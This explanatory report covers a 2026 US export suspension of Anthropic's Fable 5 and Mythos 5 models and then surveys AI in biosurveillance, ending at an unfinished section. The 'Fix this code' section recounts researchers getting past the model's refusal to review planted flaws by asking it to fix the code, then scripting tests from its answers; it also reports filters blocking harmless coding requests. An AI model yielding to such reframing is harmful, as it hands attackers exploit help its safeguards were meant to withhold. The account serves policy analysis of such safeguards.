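Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that blocked most security work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defenders. That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic switched both off for everyone to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive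 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved for more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Order withdrawn | Order withdrawn |
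| 1 July | Back for the public | Back for approved users, with talks continuing about other partners |

The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* relays a Bloomberg report that Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos could still use the earlier Mythos Preview. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been about to get access but learned that it would not. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale to everyone.

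### The government's reasons

The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If the officials were right, anyone with an account could use a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release without safeguards.

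Officials also worried about Chinese access. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. China could have used the model for attacks or trained its own models on Mythos's answers. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their discussions of the safeguards.

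The two sides disagree about what happened that day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix it. A senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. But a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

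Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick's legal basis was partly a rule about technology that might reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm thought the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for that concern, but it knew of no precedent for applying the rule to all foreigners worldwide. The Commerce Department had also advised companies for years that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, was not an export.

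In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives an export lawyer's argument that officials should stop the export first and examine the technical evidence afterwards. They can lift a suspension later, but they can't take back a capability that has already reached a foreign power. This is a good argument if the danger is serious and the examination is quick. It fits the fear of Chinese copying better than it fits a trick that revealed nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

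Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also said that no other department had conducted a review, and that the law did not require one (S&P Global (2026)).

Critics suspected other motives. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, and Senator Mark Warner asked whether the administration's hostility to the company had influenced the decision, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Warner accepted that export limits on frontier models might sometimes be justified. Sacks denied that the earlier disputes played any part.

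### "Fix this code"

Anthropic had sent Amazon's findings to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and a member of a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read them. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. The model refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the patches.

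The echo server from the beginning shows why this worked. A model that fixes the code has to add the missing length check, and anyone who compares the two versions can see where the flaw was. Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that fixes bugs and tests the fixes. But Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker can make the same request.

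Her account makes the findings sound slightly milder than Anthropic's account does. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Three of them (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7) could also find all the vulnerabilities in the report.

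Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that the danger was small, but its test is more specific than anything officials said in public, and other researchers who have the report could repeat it. The officials' statement that five other companies had unlocked the model's full abilities is harder to assess, because the officials gave Fox Business no details of what those companies did.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. She was partly right. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8, but the company admits that the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this hurts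 the organisations that most need help, since most of them will never qualify for Mythos.

Neither she nor Anthropic said how often the filter interrupts defensive work. Frequent interruptions could hinder defenders more over a year than the 18-day suspension did. A developer may work for months with a model that gives slightly worse answers, but would notice losing access immediately and could switch to another model.

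### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at the security start-up Corridor, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. AI Village, a group that has run public tests of AI safeguards at the DEF CON hacking conference, helped draft it. The signatories included academics and employees of Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos. Some worked for companies that sell security services built on such models, so they had a commercial interest in access as well as expertise.

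The reported number of signatories grew from over 40 on the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), to about 100 the next day, according to Kahn. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* later reported nearly 150. A page on corsummit.netlify.app says that more than 300 people published the letter on 15 June. That number can't be right for that date, though the total may have reached it later. Nearly 150 is the highest well-supported count, and the final number is uncertain.

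The signatories wrote that it was dangerous to take "the best capabilities away from defenders without a good reason" while adversaries were advancing quickly. They also wrote that models like Mythos were very good at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good". GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi could all review code the way Amazon had described.

Together, these two points challenge the government's reasoning, because barring foreigners from one model protects nobody if other models can do the same work. But the second point weakens the first as evidence that defenders suffered, since a defender who lost Fable 5 could turn to the models on the signatories' own list. By the government's own reasoning, though, the more unusual the models' abilities were, the more it was taking from the defenders who used them.

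Two other arguments don't depend on the models being unique. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* noted that many people who maintain the open-source software Americans depend on are not American, so a rule based on nationality weakens software in the country that imposes it. Stamos feared that if the government punished a company because its model could find bugs, other companies might remove that ability from their models, and defenders would lose it far more widely than they did in June.

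### Whether anyone measured the harm

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of harm from the suspension, such as a count of delayed patches, interrupted audits or defenders who moved to other models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the loss "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities but gives no example. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority, according to Mayer Brown. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to record when they lost access and which model they used instead (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*), and such records could have supported a proper study.

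The harm may have been small. Defenders had had the new models for only three days, so few can have come to depend on them. Fable 5 already refused most security tasks, so defenders who lost it mainly lost a strong general programming tool. The signatories themselves wrote that security workers had joked about its overcautious filters on launch day.

Most open-source maintainers also had plenty of flaws left to fix. In late May, 1,499 of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched, and maintainers were patching about 3.4 a day. At that rate the backlog would have lasted more than fourteen months, so 18 days without new discoveries would hardly have slowed them down.

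The worked example from the models of attack and defence gives a rough upper limit on the suspension's harm to other defenders. In that example, 125 of 1,000 flaws were still open when attackers caught up on day 180. If the suspension had stopped all patching for 18 of those days, about 154 would have been open, which is 23% more and a real loss. But the suspension would not have stopped all patching, because engineers could still work through known flaws and use Opus 4.8 to help write the fixes.

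A few groups probably lost more than others. A company with many idle engineers, as Mozilla seems to have had that spring, could have used every extra discovery. Foreign organisations waiting for Mythos had no date for getting it. None of them has published figures either.

### AISLE's claim that defenders did not need Mythos

Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE had tested smaller models on the flaws described in Anthropic's April announcement, thought defenders had lost little of value. He wrote in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the ability to find and fix zero-days "was never locked inside Mythos". AISLE's system uses widely available models and can run on a customer's own machines without an internet connection.

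Fort based the claim on public security advisories. In its April 2026 release, the OpenSSL project credited AISLE with five vulnerabilities and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. Each company was credited with three in FreeBSD. Fort did not claim that AISLE could match Mythos at building exploits.

AISLE gains customers when people fear losing access to Mythos, so this was also an advertisement. The individual numbers are trustworthy because project maintainers decide who gets credit in their advisories, but they are a poor basis for ranking the two systems. Three flaws each is a very small sample, and public advisories leave out everything still under embargo, as Fort acknowledged. At that time, Anthropic had far more unpatched findings than patched ones.

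Good evidence supports the narrower claim that a skilled team could keep finding serious flaws in important software while Mythos 5 was off, using models the order didn't cover. But most defenders have neither AISLE's engineers nor its scaffold, so AISLE's system could replace Mythos 5 for them only if they bought it or something similar.

Three weeks before the order, Fort had told technology chiefs at NATO that if their cyber defence depended on a single US company, one government directive could take it away. He advised keeping an alternative that no supplier can switch off. Hugging Face drew a similar lesson from its break-in in July.

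### How much the case can say about caps

The June order restricted access, which for most users had the same effect as a rollback. It therefore provides almost no evidence about the harm a freeze would do, because a freeze would have left both models in use.

The June suspension is somewhat better evidence about rollbacks, but it understates the harm of a legal rollback in some ways and overstates it in others. The order bound only one company, so defenders could switch to rival products such as OpenAI's Daybreak. They couldn't do that if every frontier model were rolled back, so the suspension probably understates the harm. It also lasted only 18 days, which is too short to show what happens to a team that goes without such a model for a year. But the order came without warning late on a Friday afternoon, while a law that gave six months' notice would let companies test replacements first.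 In that respect, the suspension makes a rollback look more disruptive than it needs to be.

The case can't show how a cap would affect attackers. Anyone misusing Fable 5 lost it along with everyone else, but attackers kept their open-weight models and whatever access they had to other companies' products. Moussouris wrote that Chinese users had carried on with GPT-5.5 and other strong models. A global cap is meant to limit those models too, which the June suspension did not do.

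The suspension shows how an exemption can work. Under the letter of 26 June, institutions on an approved list could use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The government thus dropped its nationality test for employers it trusted. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included major companies and government agencies.

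The exemption took 14 days to arrive, although Anthropic already had a list of vetted defenders from Glasswing. Lutnick's letter did not restore Fable 5, the only version most small organisations could get, and European officials did not know when they would get access to either model. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, so even a hospital on it could not safely build its defences around Mythos 5.

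An exemption written into the original order would have spared vetted American defenders most of the disruption. It would have done little for foreign maintainers of widely used software, since officials were worried about foreign access.

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew all the controls after a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. By then Anthropic had added the new filter and promised the government early access to its most capable future models for testing. The company still wanted legislation that set the same rules for all frontier developers, so that defenders could be certain of their access.

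### Anthropic's own pauses in November

Five months later, Anthropic chose to slow down. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. It wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger AI.

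Anthropic had supported this kind of restraint before. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes the company's endorsement of an appeal by AI workers for tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development. Amodei had signed the appeal.

| Step | Models already in use | What defenders may miss |
|---|---|---|
| June order | Withdrawn | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless exempted |
| Delay to pretraining | Unaffected | The next model, for some weeks |
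| Pause on general releases | Unaffected | New models, unless Anthropic gives them to vetted defenders |
| 14-day wait | Unaffected | Nothing directly |

The pretraining delay works like a very short freeze at one company. It takes nothing away from defenders, so it needs no exemption for them, but it may help them only slightly. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. In the worked example, three extra days before attackers catch up would cut open flaws from 125 to about 121.

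The pause on releases could matter more. It applies to general release, so Anthropic can still give a new model to vetted defenders first, as it did with Mythos Preview in April. That would lengthen their lead time. Defenders who don't qualify would have to wait for the general release.

Anthropic had begun to widen access for defenders in August, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Business customers can run Mythos 5 on their own code through Claude Security, the company's scanning product. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions, so they can't ask it to build an exploit. The company promised $35 million in Claude credits for securing open-source software. The credits also promote Anthropic's product, and many maintainers lack time more than they lack AI.

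Anthropic will resume general releases only once it has improved its filters, so defenders outside these programmes depend on how it does that. A filter that distinguishes attackers from defenders more accurately would give these defenders a better model with fewer interruptions. But Anthropic could also make misuse harder by blocking more requests, as it did in June, and the new model would then refuse the work many of them wanted it for.

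## Biosurveillance and other biological defences

AI already helps with biosurveillance, which means watching for outbreaks through data such as clinical reports, news and genetic material in wastewater. It also helps companies check orders for synthetic DNA and scientists design vaccines and antibodies. Most of these defences run on small specialised models, on general models already in use, or on no AI at all. A shortage of samples, money or laboratory time usually limits them more than a lack of better models does.

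### From a sewage sample to a warning

A doctor who tests a patient for an infection usually has to choose what to test for. The standard PCR test uses short probes that bind to the genome of one chosen pathogen, so it often misses a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample without anyone deciding beforehand which organism to look for. With a city's sewage, it works roughly like this:

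1. Workers collect sewage as it enters a treatment plant, often a little at a time over 24 hours.
2. A laboratory filters the sample, extracts the DNA and RNA, and converts the RNA into DNA.
3. A machine sequences up to billions of short fragments, mostly 100 to 300 genetic letters long. The sequence from one fragment is called a read.
4. Software compares the reads with databases of known genomes to work out which organisms they came from.
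5. Other programs pick out suspicious reads, such as those that look engineered or become more common each week.
6. An expert examines the suspicious reads and, if they still look worrying, orders a more precise test and warns the health department.

AI can help with the last three steps. Conventional software recognises known viruses well but has nothing to compare a wholly unknown one with, whereas a trained model might detect features it shares with known viruses. To find engineered sequences, programs look for combinations that don't occur in nature, such as part of a virus joined to laboratory DNA. Spotting growth depends more on arithmetic than on AI. If a sequence makes up 2 reads per billion one week, then 4, 8 and 16 in the following weeks, it is worth investigating even if nobody recognises it, because epidemics grow that way.

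### How soon the warning comes

Any one virus makes up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined data from four sequencing studies with public health figures to estimate that share. In a week when 1% of people caught Covid, the virus would account for between 4 in 10 billion and 2 in 10 million sequencing reads, depending on the study.

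A simple example shows what this means for the delay. In an invented city of a million people, the virus makes up 1 read in 10 million when 1% of residents catch it in a week. The system raises the alarm once it has collected 100 reads of the virus in total, a threshold that Grimm and colleagues also used. The share of residents infected by then is:

share infected (%) = 100 / (reads per week × 1/10,000,000)

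With a billion reads a week, that comes to 1%. Suppose 10 people catch the virus in the first week and the number of new infections doubles every week. The table shows when the samples contain enough reads, and how many people have been infected by the time the laboratory has processed those samples.

| Reads per week | Week when samples contain enough | Infected if results take 14 days | Infected if results take 3 days | Yearly cost of sequencing |
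|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | 40,950 | 13,770 | $52,000 |
| 10 billion | 7 | 5,110 | 1,710 | $520,000 |
| 100 billion | 4 | 630 | 210 | $5.2 million |

The costs are based on a price of $1,000 per billion reads. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research group now called SecureBio Detection, estimated a slightly lower price, which was an eighth of its estimate from two years earlier. In this example, getting eight times as many reads for the same money makes the warning come three weeks earlier, without any improvement in AI.

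Getting results in 3 days instead of 14 cuts the number of people infected by about two-thirds. The city could achieve the same reduction by sequencing about three times as many reads. A more capable model could also save money and lives by recognising a threat from fewer reads. If it needed 10 reads instead of 100, the city could get the performance in the second row for the price in the first.

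But differences between sewers and between laboratory methods can matter much more. Grimm and colleagues estimated that detecting a Covid-like virus at one site before 0.01% of people had caught it would cost about $2 million a year under the conditions of one study and more than $1 billion under those of another. For norovirus, which infected people shed heavily into sewage, the range was $141,000 to $5.9 million. Laboratories can reduce the cost by using probes to capture chosen viruses before sequencing. This lowered the estimates for the Covid-like virus to between $69,100 and $287,000, but it may make unexpected viruses harder to find.

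Nasal swabs have the opposite problem. A swab from someone with a respiratory virus contains far more of the virus and less of everything else, but each swab covers only one person. Suppose a laboratory pools 500 swabs a week. If 0.1% of people are infected, the pool has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including at least one of them, and if it includes none, no model can find the virus in it. If 1% of people are infected, the chance of including at least one is more than 99%.

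### SecureBio's network

SecureBio, a non-profit organisation near Boston, runs one of the largest programmes of this kind with partners in a coalition called CASPER. The coalition's paper, *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026), describes 1,206 samples collected at 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. In a March update, SecureBio (2026) reported that CASPER had published 1.3 trillion reads, more than half of the wastewater data of this type in the main public archive. SecureBio had also collected over 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston.

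The network had detected measles 21 times. The first detection came from a single case in an area of more than a million people, but SecureBio said it did not know how many other cases the network had missed. Sequencing can also show where a virus came from. A mumps virus found downstream of an international airport matched a vaccine strain that the United States doesn't use, so it probably came from a traveller who had recently been vaccinated abroad.

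SecureBio is also the best example of frontier models being used in biosurveillance. As the number of reads grew, its software flagged more of them than its experts could review. The team now gives each flagged read to a frontier model, along with notes from other software, a tool for searching genetic databases and written criteria for judging the read. The model handles the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the experts' workload by about 80%. SecureBio did not say how often the model dismisses a read that an expert would have kept, which matters more for a warning system than the time saved.

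This is a general model in a narrow role. A freeze would leave it in use, but a rollback could give SecureBio's experts five times as many reads to review. An access restriction that relies on filters could also stop this work, because a request to examine a suspicious virus closely resembles the requests that an AI company's biological safeguards are meant to block. Commercial models' filters stopped Hugging Face's investigators in the same way.

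SecureBio's plans suggest that its main problems are slow operations and expensive supplies. The OpenAI Foundation has given it $17.2 million to cut the time from sample to result from 14 days to 3. SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from faster transport, automated laboratory work and better data processing, not from new research. Its laboratory can handle more than 80 samples a week but has been running well below that because sequencing supplies are so expensive.

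SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for biological risks, so the grant could create a conflict of interest. SecureBio says that a separate team with its own budget does the testing, and that the grant doesn't limit what SecureBio may publish.

### A model trained on sewage

A narrow system can work on the same data. *METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on more than 1.5 trillion genetic letters from sewage, mainly in California and Missouri. It works like a language model but predicts the next piece of a genetic sequence instead of the next word. The model has 7 billion parameters, and training it took less than a five-hundredth of the computation that triggers the EU's extra duties.

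In one test, the model had to distinguish reads of viruses that infect humans from other reads. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it averaged 93, while the best rival scored 88. However, the researchers had used conventional software to decide which reads came from human viruses, so the test shows that the model can reproduce that software's judgments, but not that it can recognise a virus the software would miss.

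In another test, closer to the real task, the researchers used the model to score how unexpected each sequence was and treated anything above a fixed score as foreign to sewage. Ordinary sewage averaged 1.24, human DNA 5.22 and random letters 5.83. The results imply that the model misclassified roughly 6 to 10% of the sequences, far too many for daily use. Even if it wrongly flagged only one ordinary read in 10,000, a billion ordinary reads would produce 100,000 false alarms. None of the foreign sequences came from a new virus, which might look much more like ordinary sewage than random letters do.

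Liu and colleagues called this an early study, and a later version may do better. To show that it does, researchers would need realistic tests more than a larger model.

### Rubella at the World Cup

Biosurveillance can correctly detect a virus and still raise a false alarm. During the 2026 World Cup, Biobot Analytics and Baylor College of Medicine monitored sewage at 14 American sites that served about 14 million people. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) reports that they sequenced 579 samples over ten weeks and found 133 viral species relevant to human health, but no Ebola or similar virus. Matus and Harrison write for Biobot, which sells wastewater monitoring.

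One site repeatedly showed signs of rubella (German measles). The amount of virus stayed flat from week to week, whereas an outbreak would probably have grown or faded, and the sequence matched a strain used in vaccines or laboratory work. An online search then found a nearby facility that makes rubella products. Biobot concluded that the virus most likely came from there, not from an infected person, but it had no validated wastewater PCR test for rubella to help settle the question.

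The investigation here relied mainly on a search engine and a graph of weekly counts. A language model might have found the facility sooner, but it couldn't have provided the missing test.

Biobot told its partners about worrying detections in less than 12 hours on average. Health departments then asked how confident they should be in a weak signal and what to tell the public. Matus and Harrison concluded that responding to detections needs more investment than sequencing does. Their method used probes for about 3,000 known viruses, so it could easily miss a virus unlike any of those, although they describe it as "agnostic".

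Some monitoring gives health officials little to act on even when it works. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 98.3% of air samples contained the Covid virus. A test that is nearly always positive is little help in judging whether an epidemic is growing. Influenza A was found in only 17.2% of samples, and its rise and fall closely followed national figures.

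### Scanning the news

Sequencing covers only places that collect samples. Elsewhere, the first sign of an outbreak may be a local news story about several children with an unexplained fever. Some systems scan news and official reports to find such stories early.

The World Health Organization's EIOS system gathers articles and sorts them with filters and keywords. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, tested it at Germany's public health institute over two weeks in 2023. The institute's team reported 20 threats, 16 of which it had found through EIOS using 56 chosen sources that produced 1,138 articles. Adding more than a thousand other sources raised the number of articles to 35,546 and improved detection only slightly. Even if the larger set had revealed the other four threats, staff would have had to read about 8,600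 extra articles for each one.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, report a similar experience at South Korea's health agency, where staff using EIOS found 425 events in 99,945 articles. They spotted eight of these events an average of 20 days before the World Health Organization listed them. That lead is valuable, but staff had it for fewer than 2% of the events.

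Existing language models can already sift articles. EPIWATCH, developed at the University of New South Wales, uses models built on OpenAI's technology, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance*. *Using LLMs to detect outbreaks faster*, which the Canadian company BlueDot wrote to attract customers, says the company uses language models in every part of its work, from detecting outbreaks to assessing the risk.

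Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues (2025), in *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022*, searched EPIWATCH's records for outbreaks that had no known cause at the time and found 310. In one case, EPIWATCH picked up reports of severe pneumonia in an Argentine city at least a week before the authorities notified the World Health Organization. The cause was later found to be Legionella bacteria. Most of the researchers came from the university that developed EPIWATCH. Their retrospective study shows that the information was available early, but not that anybody acted on it.

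Investigators reported a cause for only 14% of these outbreaks within three months. The share was 40% in rich countries and 11% in poorer ones, probably in part because poorer countries have fewer laboratories. Better news scanning would find more unexplained outbreaks but would not identify their causes.

These systems also pass on errors in the news. BlueDot's *OUTBREAK INSIDER* describes reports from Cambodia that the H5N1 bird flu virus was spreading from person to person. The reports rested on a mistranslation, and news outlets repeated them for weeks after BlueDot had found the error. An earlier system, Google Flu Trends, tried to estimate flu levels from internet searches but matched patterns unrelated to flu, as *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* recounts.

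A stronger language model might catch more mistranslations, but somebody often has to call a local doctor to find out what is happening. Boston University's BEACON system also scans the web for outbreaks, and human analysts check every signal, sometimes by talking to people in the region.

### Forecasting with a language model

Once an outbreak is under way, hospitals want to know how bad it will get. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities published PandemicLLM, a system that predicts whether Covid hospital admissions in each American state will rise, fall or stay level over the next one to three weeks. They built it by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta had released in 2023. It could use written information, such as descriptions of new variants and government policies, as well as the usual numerical data. In tests on 19 months of past data, it beat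 the leading conventional forecasts.

Forecasting an epidemic that has already happened is easier than forecasting a new one, and Llama 2's training data included text written during the pandemic. A stronger general model might reason better about a new disease, but it would still depend on reports from hospitals and laboratories. A freeze would not affect PandemicLLM, and even a rollback to the models of 2023 would leave Llama 2 available.

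### Checking orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms before filling them. The usual method compares each order with a database of known threats, which requires little or no AI. But AI protein design tools can now redesign a known protein so that its sequence looks quite different from the original.

Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and co-authors, including people who build screening software, tested this weakness in a 2025 paper in *Science*. They used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer and checked whether four screening programs would still detect them. The programs missed many. The researchers warned the developers before publishing, and most of the programs were updated. Afterwards, the programs detected about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

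Nobody made any of the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful. The researchers withheld some of their data from the public and arranged for a biosecurity organisation to decide who could see it. Defenders designed this restriction, and it let them share the details with people who maintain screening software.

The episode resembles the discovery and patching of a software flaw, except that the update had to reach only a fairly small number of companies. The update helps only where those companies install it and screen their orders. Better screening may need new methods, because software that looks only for similar sequences will have trouble detecting a protein that does the same job in an unfamiliar form.

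Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that specialised systems can screen DNA orders but "off‑the‑shelf chatbots" will not. The threat in Wittmann's study also came from specialised tools, so a cap meant for frontier models might not remove either the tools that create the threat or those that defend against it.

### Vaccines and antibodies

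EVEscape, a narrow AI system from researchers at Harvard and Oxford, predicts which mutations could help a virus escape the immune system, so vaccine makers can prepare for them. Its creators reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a version trained only on data from before the pandemic predicted later mutations in the Covid virus about as well as large laboratory experiments did. Those experiments need antibodies from people who have already been infected or vaccinated, so EVEscape could be useful earlier.

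With a prediction like this, vaccine makers know where to look, but they still have to choose a version, manufacture it and show regulators that it works. Moderna's Covid vaccine shows how long each step can take. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome around 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled on the vaccine's design two days later, so an AI that produced the design instantly would have saved two days. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, and American regulators authorised it on 18 December, 340 days after the design was ready.

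That comparison slightly understates how much AI could help, because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses before 2020. Designing a vaccine for an unstudied virus could take much longer, and there is still no HIV vaccine after four decades of work. AI could also help by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail in trials.

General models have begun to help with this kind of design. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described a "Virtual Lab" in which several copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as a research team. The model planned the project and wrote code to run narrow tools, which designed 92 small antibodies against newer Covid variants. Two were especially promising in laboratory tests. None had gone through clinical trials, where most drug candidates fail.

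Some of the work that critics of a pause want to protect doesn't depend on frontier chatbots. Londoño cites AI-designed viruses that kill resistant bacteria, and these came from Evo, a family of models trained on genomes.

### What a stronger model could speed up

| Defence | Kind of AI | What mainly limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching reads to known genomes | Conventional software | Samples and sequencing costs |
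| SecureBio's review of flagged reads | General model in a narrow role | Sequencing costs, transport and laboratory time |
| METAGENE-1 | Narrow system | Accuracy, and a lack of tests on new viruses |
| EIOS | Mostly keyword filters | Staff time |
| EPIWATCH and BlueDot | General models in narrow roles, with narrow tools | Checking reports on the ground |
| PandemicLLM | General model in a narrow role | Health data and live testing |
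| DNA screening | Conventional software and narrow systems | Adoption, and recognising unfamiliar proteins |
| EVEscape | Narrow system | Manufacturing, trials and approval |
| Virtual Lab | General model directing narrow systems | Laboratory tests and trials |

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, makes an ambitious case for using frontier models in biosurveillance. It imagines a system that scans billions of sequencing reads a day from aircraft wastewater and picks out a few hundred unusual ones. A protein-folding model predicts what each sequence would produce. An AI agent then rules out the harmless ones and alerts a person to a protein that resembles one from influenza, even though the genetic sequence matches no known virus. A human team could not investigate that many reads every day, so a more reliable agent would be a real advance.

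However, the institute says it is hard to predict which use of AI will prove most valuable, and the bottlenecks it lists are samples and money for sequencing. It proposes spending up to $100 million a year, including $80 million to collect and sequence more samples. The largest part, $44 million, would pay for swabbing travellers at 20 airports, which the institute calculates could reveal a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it.

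Stronger general models could also help indirectly, by running laboratory robots, writing better analysis software or suggesting new sampling methods. As they took on more of the work, fewer of the limits in the table would remain. This is the most serious biological argument against a long freeze, because an AI that sped up every stage of vaccine development could save far more lives than one that only sorted reads. But these models don't exist yet, and even perfect ones would leave some delays, such as the time a trial needs to show whether vaccinated people get ill.

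### The same models and the threat

Models that know enough biology to help defenders may also help someone cause an outbreak. SecureBio reports that frontier models now outscore every human expert it has tested on questions in the expert's own field. The Institute for Progress describes similar results from a test of 322 questions by 57 virologists. These tests measure knowledge, not the ability to carry out difficult laboratory work, but both organisations treat the results as a reason to build defences quickly.

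As in software, a stronger model could help an attacker sooner than it helps defenders. If its safeguards fail, an attacker can get advice from it on the day it comes out, while a health agency still has to obtain samples, sequencing supplies and staff. The institute thinks building its proposed network would take two to three years. At the current pace, developers would release several more generations of models in that time.

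This means that defenders could gain from a pause even if it denied them better models, because most of what they need to build doesn't depend on those models. It doesn't prove that stronger models favour attackers overall. An attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and DNA screening may block an order. Health agencies are also short of experts, as SecureBio was when its reviewers were overloaded. Nobody has published a comparison good enough to show which side gains more from a given improvement.

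Defenders would benefit only if someone paid to build the surveillance systems. In May 2026, funding for the American government's wastewater monitoring was due to run out unless Congress added more, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026). ADLM, an association of laboratory professionals, wrote in a letter requesting more money that the government's pathogen-sequencing programme receives $43 million a year, although the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that it needs up to $175 million. The American Society for Microbiology welcomed the programme's first increase since 2023. For the 2027 budget, the CDC has requested money to develop a "Biothreat Radar" that would include metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry.

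## Could a cap exempt defensive systems?

Most of the biological defences and many of the software ones run on small or existing models. A cap could exempt them if the limit were high enough. But proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand, and the strictest would apply to some narrow biological models as well as to chatbots. If defenders needed a model above the limit, lawmakers would also have to decide who could have one and how to check what they did with it.

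### What the proposals would ban

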